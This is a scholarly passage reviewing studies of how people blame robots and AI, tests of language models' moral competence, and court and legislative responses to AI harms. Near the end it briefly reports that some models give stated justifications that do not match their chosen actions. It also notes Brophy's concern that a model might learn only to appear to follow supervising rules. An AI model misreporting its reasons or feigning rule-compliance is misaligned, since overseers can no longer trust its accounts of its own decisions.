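*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) added a company to the comparison because people already blame companies without thinking they have human minds. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed their checks.

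In the story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Stuart and Kneer varied three things:

- Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions".
- Jarvis either knew or did not know about the pollution.
- Either a dry season made many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

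Each participant read one of the twelve versions. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally.

Participants' judgments of blame and wrongness depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Stuart and Kneer report each factor's influence as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers associated with that factor once the other factors are set aside. For blame, it was 22% for knowledge and 4% for the type of agent. For wrongness, it was 19% and close to zero. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee, though the difference was not significant when Jarvis did not know about the pollution and nobody was harmed.

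Stuart and Kneer were surprised that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm, since people usually blame a human more when an act turns out badly. They suggest that after a serious harm people look for the human who is really responsible. That may be so, but the evidence is thin, because the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not. In their later experiment, described below, the outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot.

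### Did participants mean it literally?

People may say that a robot "knew" about the pollution only loosely, as they say a phone "thinks" it is in another city. To test this, Stuart and Kneer showed the story again and asked participants how far they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted, that Jarvis "knew" it (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information that it would be, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people were speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the cautious statements for the robot but not for the employee. However, the pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the employee, the company and the robot.

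Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute mental states such as knowledge to robots, and still do so when offered weaker descriptions. The test supports this less well than it seems to. An employee who has read the warning on the fertiliser literally knows that it pollutes, so participants should have found "knew" odd in quotation marks when it described her. Yet they rated it much the same as "knew" without them, which suggests that many paid little attention to the punctuation. Participants could also consistently agree with all four statements, since anyone who knows something has information about it, so their agreement does not show which statement they thought most accurate. Half of the participants had also read in the story that Jarvis "knows this", and may have accepted it as part of the fiction, as readers of a fable accept that a fox knows the grapes are out of reach.

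A better test would make people choose between two senses of "know". For example, it could ask whether the robot knew about the pollution the way a person would, or only the way a smoke alarm knows there is a fire.

### What a robot must be able to do

If people blame a machine because they think it knew what it was doing, they should blame it less when it seems incapable of knowing. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested this with 347 participants in the United States. Jarvis was now always a robot, and it used a fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance that it would pollute the groundwater. Participants read about one of three robots:

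- The unsophisticated robot has concepts such as *potato* and *dollar* but not *pollution* or *human health*, and can interact with people only in limited ways.
- The semi-sophisticated robot has these further concepts, can use language, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking. Psychologists call this last ability theory of mind.
- The sophisticated robot also has something analogous to emotions. For instance, it learns the concept of distress by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

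Participants thought the unsophisticated robot much less reckless than the other two and blamed it much less. The type of robot accounted for about 35% of the variation in judgements of recklessness and 13% of the variation in blame. Judgements of the other two robots did not differ significantly, so the quasi-emotions had no detectable effect.

Kneer and Stuart infer that people start to blame a machine once it has theory of mind. But the semi-sophisticated robot also gained new concepts and language, so any of these additions could explain the result. The story about the unsophisticated robot is also confusing, because the robot is aware of a risk of pollution but has no concept of pollution. Some participants may have given the robot low ratings because they could not see how both could be true.

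The result for emotions counts only slightly against Véliz and Rodogno, who think that a moral agent must be able to feel, because a robot can link distress with a low battery without feeling anything. No participant read about a robot that really suffered, so the experiment does not show whether people would blame such a robot more.

Participants thought that all three robots had acted about equally wrongly, even though they blamed the unsophisticated one much less. They seem willing to say that a machine did something wrong without blaming it, which Semler's distinction between deontic and responsible moral agents allows. But "it was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer" could also mean that it should not have been used, whoever made the decision. Kneer and Stuart assume that people call only actions wrong, and the answers about the unsophisticated robot give some reason to doubt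 this.

### Blame shared with the people involved

Real machines seldom act without people involved. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gives the example of a patient who dies because an AI tool wrongly classed them as low priority when they arrived at hospital. The people who built the tool, the hospital that bought it and the staff who relied on it could all be to blame. If experimenters ask only about the machine, they may push participants to put blame on it that they would rather put elsewhere.

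Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked instead what kind of responsibility people give to a machine and to a person doing the same job. They used the cases of 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-assessment program called COMPAS had scored. In one experiment, with 200 participants, an AI program or a human judge advised the judge who decided whether to grant bail. In another, with 194 participants, the AI program or the human made the decision. Each participant read about eight defendants, four with the AI and four with a human, and learned whether each defendant had committed another crime within two years. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 to 3.

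| Sense of responsibility | What the statement claimed | Human compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | It should see that the defendant's rights are protected | Higher for humans |
| Task | Protecting these rights is its job | Higher for humans |
| Authority | It is in charge of this | Higher for humans |
| Power | It has the skills for this | Higher for humans |
| Answerability | It should justify its advice or decision | Slightly higher for human advisers, no clear difference for decision-makers |
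| Cause | Its advice or decision led to the outcome | Similar |
| Blame or praise | It deserves blame or praise for the outcome | Blame similar; more praise for human decision-makers |
| Liability | It should compensate those who were harmed | Similar |

(Half of the participants read statements about preventing further crimes instead of protecting rights.)

Participants gave the AI and the human judge similar ratings for blame, and were about equally reluctant to blame either. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all for both, and the averages for cause and praise were already close to the neutral midpoint.

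Participants agreed most strongly that both should justify what they had done. This fits Tigard's suggestion that a machine might be answerable without being accountable in every other way. A more modest explanation is that people facing jail want reasons, and do not much mind whether the program gives them or somebody else explains what the program did.

### The driver and the assistant

Participants in the bail experiments rated the person and the machine separately, so they did not have to divide responsibility between them. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked about both at once. In their main study, 746 participants read about a driver with an AI assistant that only gives warnings. The scenarios varied whether the assistant was on, whether it warned by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and whether the car crashed. Participants rated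 the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

Scores depended heavily on whether the assistant was switched on, but not on how it gave its warnings. After a crash, an active assistant scored 47 points higher than an inactive one (an effect size of 0.95), and the driver scored 28 points lower when the assistant was active (0.54). When there was no crash, switching the assistant on raised its score by 137 points (3.49) and lowered the driver's by 43 (0.95). Yet in every version, participants also said that the assistant was a tool.

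These increases start from a very low point. After a crash with the assistant switched off, participants rated it 143 points below the driver. The driver's average could be at most 100, so the assistant's was at most −43. An increase of 47 brings it to at most 4, about the middle of the scale. Participants were therefore less firm in denying that the active assistant was responsible for the crash, but on average they still did not agree that it was.

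Participants were far more willing to call the machine responsible when the crash was avoided, and in that case rated it about as responsible as the driver. But they may only have been judging what caused the outcome. People say that a seat belt saved someone's life without thinking it deserves moral credit.

To find out whether the word "AI" mattered, Longin and colleagues ran a follow-up with 194 participants, using an ordinary warning system without AI. Participants did not hold the device more responsible for a crash when it was switched on. They still rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower on average when it was on, but this difference was not significant in the main analysis. Calling the device an AI therefore seems to make people assign it some responsibility. The follow-up covered only crashes, so it did not test whether people would also credit an ordinary warning system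 with preventing one. The largest effects in the main study have no comparison of this kind.

People tend to blame the driver more than the car when the two share control and both make mistakes in an accident. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports this finding from a study in which researchers asked almost 5,000 people about such accidents. Strasser would question this verdict, since she suspects that a capable driving system can deserve more of the blame than the driver.

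### Whether blaming the machine excuses the people

In the third study by Meier and colleagues, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the human. Kneer and Stuart looked for the same effect in their story about the farm. Participants thought the company that owned Jarvis had been more reckless and acted more wrongly if the robot was unsophisticated. Kneer and Stuart conclude that a more sophisticated robot takes some of the blame away from its owner. However, the effect on blame itself was small and just short of significance (p = 0.055). Participants may also have been judging the owner's decision, since it is worse to put a robot in charge of fertiliser if it does not know what pollution is than if it is capable. In that case, they did not blame the owner more because the robot had less blame to take over.

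If people do treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided, they are sometimes mistaken, since accomplices can all be fully guilty. This mistake would let a company reduce public anger at its managers by describing its software as more intelligent, without changing anything the managers did.

### Punishing a machine that cannot suffer

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked about punishment as well as responsibility. They surveyed 3,315 people in the United States and then repeated the survey with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human who had committed a legal offence in medicine or in war, either under supervision or completely autonomously. Participants rated the agent's responsibility, the punishment it should get and its awareness of what it was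 doing. These were the averages, on four-point scales that run from 0 to 3:

| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

The participants who read about a machine also answered questions about punishing machines, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they denied that punishment would provide retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), though they thought machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation, and giving them physical independence (−0.55), without which it is hard to see how a court could punish them. Many people therefore wanted to punish machines even though they thought them barely aware of their actions and did not expect punishment to achieve retribution or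 deterrence.

The average score of 1.42 for the punishment of machines hides a good deal of disagreement. The standard deviation was 1.28, which is very high for a four-point scale. Together, these figures imply that about 70% of the answers were either 0 or 3, and that about a third or more were 0. Many people rejected punishment altogether, as one would expect from the no-go intuition, and a somewhat smaller group wanted as much of it as the scale allowed.

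It is unclear what the second group meant by punishment. People who thought the machine could learn did not want more punishment (the correlation was −0.02), though they should have if punishment meant repairing or retraining it. People who expected punishment to deter (0.34) or to provide retribution (0.28) did want more. They seem to have wanted a response to the wrong more than the correction of a fault. The philosopher John Danaher had predicted such a "retribution gap", in which people want somebody to suffer for a harm but can find no suitable target.

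People's wish to punish a robot may depend on whether they are in the room with it. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, found that people were more likely to punish a robot than to blame it, but more likely to punish it online than in person. In their laboratory study, participants would neither blame nor punish the robot. Clicking on a number is easy, but people may feel silly scolding an actual machine. Nearly all the other experiments took place online, so they may overstate how willing people are to blame machines in ordinary life.

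### How well the intuition survives

Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, reviewed 36 studies and concluded that people attribute "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. They note that researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency, so most studies rely on indirect signs such as blame. "Partial" could therefore mean that most people regard a machine as a moral agent to some degree, as they regard a child, or it could be the average of some people who think machines are moral agents and others who think the idea is absurd. The punishment survey points towards the second reading, at least for punishment.

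People's willingness to blame a robot depends heavily on what they read about its knowledge and abilities, and somewhat on its role. According to Kneer and Stuart, some studies of automated cars that hit a pedestrian found that people blamed the car less than a human driver, but even in those studies almost half of the participants thought the autopilot blameworthy. The way people's answers change fits the belief that *simple* machines cannot deserve blame, which is weaker than the belief that no machine ever could. People who held the stronger belief would not change their answers when a robot acquired a few more concepts.

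People's answers also change with the wording of the question. In the bail experiments, participants agreed that the AI should justify itself but not that it should compensate anyone. The passengers and critics who say that a machine was "responsible" for an accident may mean any of the eight senses of the word, and some of these, such as cause, are compatible with every no-go argument. In Longin and colleagues' study, the same people who called the assistant a tool gave it a share of the responsibility, which is a contradiction only if they meant the kind of responsibility that a tool cannot have.

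The evidence about different populations is weaker. Most participants were Americans who do paid tasks online. In the bail experiments, about two-thirds were under 35 and nearly 60% described themselves as liberal. Longin and colleagues found no effect of gender or education. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that people in Japan, like Americans, place extra blame on a robot that fails to act, but two wealthy countries with large technology industries are a narrow sample. Tok and colleagues report that age and cultural context can affect how people see machines.

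Reflection has received the least attention. In the punishment survey, participants considered whether punishing a machine would achieve anything before they read the story, and many still recommended punishment. This suggests that a brief reminder of the difficulties is not enough to change people's minds, but it was a weak test because the survey gave them no arguments. Researchers could let participants judge a case, read the best arguments on each side, and then judge it again. They could also ask about a person and a machine in the same session, since someone who rates a robot 5 out of 7 may want to revise that rating after giving a human the same one.

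The machines in these stories also differ from the ones people now use. They manage fields, warn drivers or recommend bail, and the participants never talk to them. A language-model agent can answer an accusation with an excuse or an apology. Tok and colleagues found that human-like behaviour leads people to see more moral agency in a machine, so a fluent reply might increase blame. It might also reduce blame, as apologies do between people. Someone who has seen a chatbot apologise repeatedly for the same mistake may take its apology less seriously than a participant in 2021 would have.

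### Where the judgements come from

Both people's reluctance to blame machines and their readiness to do so may have little to do with whether machines deserve blame. According to *Who is responsible?* (2025), some social psychologists think that blame evolved to control other people's behaviour and enforce cooperation. If they are right, people should tend to blame whatever seems likely to respond to blame, including a machine that talks, whether or not it can understand the complaint.

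Lima and colleagues, in the bail study, cite psychological research which found that people look for an intentional agent to hold responsible for a harm and, if they can't find one, start to see intentions in other things. A vignette that mentions a robot and its victims but not the robot's programmers could therefore make the robot seem more like an agent.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. *Who is responsible?* describes hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Someone who has just read that the groundwater made people ill may feel that the robot should have foreseen it. The paper also describes a tendency to spread credit for good events over more people than blame for bad ones. This could help explain why participants gave the driving assistant so much credit when the crash was avoided.

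People may refuse to blame a machine because they want to keep attention on its makers. Stuart and Kneer explain their surprising result this way, and Johnson and Véliz similarly worry about letting designers escape blame. People may also be following a stereotype of machines as cold and mindless. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* describes two opposing ideals that lead people to accept AI in moral decisions. Under the first, a machine is suitable because it applies rules consistently and has no mind to interfere. Under the second, a decision-maker needs empathy, so people accept a machine only if they attribute a mind to it. Someone who holds the first ideal may see nothing in a machine to blame because it lacks a mind, and may like it for the same reason.

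None of these explanations is specific enough to dismiss everyone's judgement, since people who want a culprit may still find the right one. But they weaken arguments on both sides that appeal to widespread agreement, because many people would probably blame a machine that spoke fluently, and many would refuse to blame one that looked mechanical, however much either one understood.

### Blaming a machine and its being to blame

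Stuart and Kneer accept that people's willingness to blame machines does not settle whether machines are proper targets of blame. They add that blame is a social phenomenon and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion does decide who gets blamed, and companies and governments have good reason to find out in advance who that will be. But this does not make the public right, just as the blame of a billion television viewers did not make Champagne's tourist a spy.

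*Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming a robot violates the rational constraints on blame, resentment, forgiveness and punishment, and is also morally wrong. If so, the experiments have measured how often people make this mistake. Someone who accepts the simple version of the social account cannot call it a mistake, because on that version whoever is held responsible is responsible. She would have to conclude that Jarvis is already partly responsible, or that it is responsible among some participants and not among others.

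The experiments are more useful on the careful version of the social account, because they can show which standards people apply when they blame. The clearest finding is that people care whether an agent knew what it was doing, and this holds for employees, companies and robots. But no vignette can show that a real machine meets that standard, because participants are simply told that Jarvis knows about the pollution, or that it understands what humans are thinking. Johnson could agree with every participant that a robot with real knowledge and intentions would deserve blame, and still deny that any computer has them.

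The experiments therefore bear on the first premise of a no-go argument, about what moral agency requires, and hardly at all on the second, about what machines lack. Even for the first premise, they leave out the most disputed condition, consciousness. Participants were not told whether Jarvis, the robot in the stories, was conscious. Those who blamed it may have thought consciousness was unnecessary, or may have assumed that anything that knows, decides and reads minds must be conscious.

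Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by telling some participants that Jarvis understands what it is doing to the villagers but has never felt anything, and telling others that it understands and feels as people do. If the two groups blamed Jarvis equally, defenders of the consciousness requirement could no longer claim that common sense supports them, though they could still argue that common sense is wrong.

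## Tests of moral competence in current language models

Researchers have to test a real machine to learn what it understands, whereas the experimenters decided what Jarvis understood. The weakest no-go arguments, which concern only present systems, depend on such tests.

### Acceptable answers and the reasons for them

The philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them because of morally relevant considerations. For example, someone who has memorised an advice column can give good advice about the problems it covers without understanding why the advice is good.

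In 2026 May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in the journal Nature. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, they identify several difficulties:

- Language models have already met the standard moral test questions, and commentary on them, in their training data. They are also good at guessing what a questioner wants to hear. Testers should therefore write new questions designed to defeat both recall and guessing.
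- Models are brittle. In one case, they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they replied briefly in their own words or picked from a list. Testers should repeat each question in several wordings and formats.
- Whether an act is right can depend on many details of the situation, while other details make no difference. Testers should substitute details of both kinds into the same question.
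- Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. No clever question can remove this difficulty, and the researchers suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be. Most existing tests could not show whether a system is morally competent. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise evaluators for mainly checking whether models match human judgements, which a model could do without being competent.

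### Changing one detail at a time

Suppose Tom tells his wife that he will be working late on Monday, which is a lie. A tester asks a model many times whether this was wrong, to see how much its answers vary by chance. She then adds that Tom will be preparing his wife's surprise party, which most people would accept as an excuse. Finally, she goes back to the original story and changes Monday to Tuesday. There are four possible results:

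| | The party changes the answer | The party makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **The day makes no difference** | The model responds to the relevant detail only | The model applies a rigid rule against lying |
| **The day changes the answer** | Almost any change affects the model | The model responds to the wrong detail |

The tester has to decide in advance which details matter and which way each should change the answer. Otherwise she could count any change as sensitivity to reasons.

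A model could still get the best result by having learned that stories about surprise parties usually end in approval. The tester can check for this by adding that Tom's wife has begged him never to give her a surprise party. A model responding only to the words "surprise party" would still excuse him. Each variation the model judges correctly makes it less likely that a memorised association explains its answers.

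Researchers can also look inside models whose internal workings are open to inspection. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) covers 14 of them. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences that end in "is morally" and differ in one morally important detail. In every model, they found components whose output shifted the moral answer when copied from one sentence to the other. But such a component might respond to norms of every kind, or just to certain words. The researchers therefore wrote 282 further pairs, including some about etiquette, prudence or taste, because a component that reacts the same way to bad manners and theft is not specifically tracking morality.

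### Family ties and foul smells

Two 2026 studies each carry out roughly half of the test. Both use MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios that each offer two actions, at least one of which usually breaks a common moral rule.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied moral scenarios in ways known to affect people's judgments. In one scenario, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. A variation might stress the lives this would save, describe the hostages' terrified screams, or turn the hostages into "your family". Across 22 models, most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks a moral rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios shifted in the same direction, by 12 points for family ties, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for stressing the benefits. Most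 models shifted most when the benefits were stressed. Models that agreed with people about the original scenarios did not reliably shift as people did when the details changed.

These models were not applying rigid rules, but that doesn't show that they changed their answers for good reasons. Sauter and Schirmer kept the main outcomes fixed and made some of them more prominent. A careful judge who had already considered the hostages' fear might see no reason to change her mind after reading about their screams. Moral philosophers also disagree about whether someone may break a rule for his family that he may not break for strangers.

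Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether irrelevant material changes models' moral choices. They placed a short story, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell for example, before scenarios such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Even when the right choice was obvious, the unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30% on average. Every kind of story lowered its score, including the pleasant ones, so the extra text itself may have disrupted this small model. The much larger GPT-4.1 was less affected, and on two further sets of moral questions the stories had no significant effect on it.

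Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user might be in a bad mood after living with a messy roommate. It seems to have been predicting what such a person would do instead of answering the question of what to do.

Irrelevant details affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute some of this research. A no-go argument under which moral agents must be completely immune to such influences would therefore exclude human beings. The fair comparison is with ordinary adults answering the same questions, but Shaw and colleagues did not give their questions to people. Neither study tests the same model with both kinds of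 change to the same scenario, as a full test would require.

### Noticing what matters

Both studies give the model a short scenario already reduced to its morally relevant facts. Outside a test, an agent has to pick out those facts for itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared six models with people on this task. The first experiment used 12 published vignettes, and the second used 12 new ones that mix the important facts with irrelevant ones and avoid morally loaded words. In each experiment, almost 600 assessors compared pairs of answers and chose the better one.

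The table gives the chance that an assessor would prefer a model's answer to a lay person's when the question was which features of the case mattered morally. These figures are calculated from the coefficients that Kilov and colleagues report.

| | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek Chat | 54% | 47% |
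| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new vignettes, the models did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features they had picked out and at drawing a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues infer that standard tests spare the models the hardest step, which is picking out the relevant features. They may be right, but the new vignettes differed from the old ones in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the models did worse because of the irrelevant details, the plainer language or the lack of familiar cases. All six models are also old now.

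The assessors, who were members of the public, did not prefer professional philosophers' answers to lay people's. Either philosophers have no advantage on such cases or the assessors could not detect one. The style of the answers may also have influenced them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds.

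Seth Lazar, who worked on this study, has since defended a more optimistic view. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models scored between 68% and 72% against the checklists when they wrote free-form analyses of 100 dilemmas. The models were then asked to write their own checklists, which captured between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar argue that the earlier scores were low partly because nobody had asked the models for everything relevant.

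The comparison shows that the models can produce the relevant considerations on request, but four small models scored nearly as well, between 81% and 86%. One of them was Llama 3.2 3B, whose choices Shaw and colleagues had swayed with stories about smells and picnics. Evidently, a model can list most of what matters in a dilemma while something irrelevant still affects its choice. Listing many considerations is therefore good evidence that a model has moral knowledge, but only weak evidence that this knowledge guides what it does.

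*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which classified over 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, gives more direct evidence of this separation. In some models, the stated justification systematically failed to fit the chosen action. The models also gave nearly the same kind of reasoning whichever dilemma they faced. Those whose justifications did not fit their actions resemble Champagne's robot, which acts on one set of principles and reports another.

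### Competence without agency

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that people can decide whether to use a language model without settling whether it is a moral agent. Older criteria for moral machines depended on someone being able to read the machine's rules, but a language model's processing is spread over billions of parameters. Brophy therefore proposes ten criteria that mostly concern behaviour. A model should conform to widely accepted moral norms, adapt to the relevant details of a situation, keep to its values, withstand hostile conditions and accept correction. It should also offer reasons that people can assess, even if it constructs them after the decision. The remaining criteria are trustworthiness, awareness of moral disagreement, moral imagination and enough independence to operate within ethical limits.

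On Brophy's view, a driverless bus that met all ten criteria would only simulate moral agency. He assumes that language models lack consciousness, understanding and human-like intentions, and he sets responsibility aside. His criteria may be what a bus company needs, but he defines competence as reliable behaviour, so he largely abandons May's distinction between acceptable answers and answers given for the right reasons.

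Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue for part of what Brophy assumes:

1. Even a basic agent pursues goals of its own and adapts to its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it moves towards food.
2. An autonomous agent can also reflect on its values and revise them, and nobody has imposed those values through manipulation or oppression.
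3. Current AI systems pursue objectives fixed by their design and training, and cannot critically revise the values they have been given.
4. So current AI systems are neither genuine agents nor autonomous.

The argument about basic agency is less convincing. A bacterium did not choose its goal either, since evolution gave it one. Formosa and colleagues also say that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens. But a language-model agent that reads an error message and tries another method is adapting to its surroundings, at least until the task ends.

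Formosa and colleagues' claim about revising values is stronger, and testers could examine part of it. They could give a model a good argument against one of its values, and then a bad argument that the user repeats insistently. If the model revised the value in response to both arguments or neither, that would support Formosa and colleagues. If it revised the value only in response to the good argument, and the change lasted beyond the conversation, Formosa and colleagues would have to rely more on where the model's values came from.

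They allow that a future system might achieve a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness, through a hybrid approach to ethical decisions. Because they hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients, such a machine could wrong people but could not be wronged. Brophy is sceptical about one kind of hybrid, in which a system of fixed rules supervises a language model, because the model might learn only to appear to follow the rules.

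### Which premises the tests can reach

A no-go argument may rest on the premise that current models are morally incompetent or insensitive to moral reasons. Tests can undermine either premise. Suppose a model handled new cases as well as ordinary adults do, changing its answers in response to relevant details and ignoring irrelevant ones. It would meet at least the part of Semler's account of reasons-responsiveness that requires an agent to decide differently when the reasons differ. Véliz could still deny that the model was responding to those details *as reasons*.

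No study described here shows a model doing this well. The results support the second premise for some small models and leave it open for the best current ones. Nearly all the tests are also limited to what a model would say or choose in a story. A model that answers correctly about Tom might behave differently when it has access to someone's email, so researchers need to make the same changes of detail to tasks in which the model acts.

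Test scores cannot settle other premises. A zombie would get the same score as the person it duplicates, so no score can show that a model is conscious. Beth's score would not reveal that her values came from brainwashers, so scores cannot test the history condition either. No score could refute Keshet's claim that a model's words mean nothing to the model.

### Testing a model by itself

Sauter and Schirmer gave a model each scenario in a separate session so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. This is good experimental practice, but it removes most of what matters on a social account. People hold one another responsible over time. They remember what someone said last week, ask her to justify it, and notice whether she makes amends. To test whether a model can take part in this, researchers would have to let it deal with the same people for months, with a record of its promises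 and mistakes. Even then, on the simple version of the social account, the result would depend on whether those people held the model responsible.

On a distributed account, the thing to test may be a whole hospital ward or benefits office. The models in the study by Kilov and colleagues were weakest at noticing what mattered and better at reasoning about what they had noticed. If a nurse picked out the important facts and a model reasoned about them, the two together might do better than either alone. Shaw and colleagues similarly recommend separating fact-gathering from decisions and giving the model only the core facts, which could improve the decisions without changing the model. A competent model could also be part of an incompetent system, for example if it warned that a patient was in danger but nobody was assigned to read its warnings.

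## How courts, lawmakers and companies assign responsibility

On a social account, how people respond when a machine causes harm is part of the evidence about whether the machine is a moral agent. Participants in experiments rate blame in invented stories, whereas courts, legislatures and companies have to decide who pays, who apologises and what changes.

### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While booking flights between Vancouver and Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The policy on another page of the website excluded requests made after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and won 812.02 Canadian dollars, including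 interest and fees.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a "remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

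So Rivers, rather than the airline, spelled out the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline's argument also covered its human representatives, so it would have freed the airline from liability for a clerk's mistake. Companies are normally responsible for what their clerks tell customers, although clerks are moral agents. Air Canada would therefore probably have lost even if its chatbot had been a moral agent.

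Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. This test did not concern the chatbot's mind either. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers had no evidence about what kind of program it was, because the airline supplied none. The legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

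### Laws that deny personhood

Some American states have gone further and barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), which dates from 2022, prohibits granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes weather and astronomical objects. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines legal personhood as having legal rights and obligations, so Utah courts may not treat a machine as a legal person that owes compensation.

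The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states whose legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. The count includes a 2023 North Dakota law, but Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) points out that legislators removed the ban before passing that bill, leaving only a definition of "person" for interpreting other statutes. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a bill excluding AI from personhood, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

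The two earliest bans had little to do with machines. Liebman, a law professor, studied the hearings and found that Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, mainly wanted to protect agriculture and the use of natural resources from campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Utah's sponsor complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. One Idaho senator said that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The bans hardly reflect a considered judgement about whether a machine could act for moral reasons.

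Later bills target AI. Evans (2025) writes in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that a bill in Ohio would in effect outlaw the defence that "the AI did it". The bill, Ohio House's *House Bill 469*, was still before a House committee in April 2026, according to the legislature's record. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Unlike Ohio's bill, which addresses what people may blame on machines, Maynard's comparison concerns what people owe to them.

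Companies posed a problem for the Idaho bill, as they do for the consciousness requirement. Nichols's first draft banned personhood for "animals" and "inanimate objects", which would have covered human beings and arguably companies. Her second draft added the word "nonhuman" and protected companies and municipalities. When Senator Michelle Stennett asked why companies should be persons if other nonhuman things could not, Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect companies. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who thinks the ban conflicts with Idaho's recognition of AI-operated companies. Such a company could be a legal person even though the software making its decisions could not.

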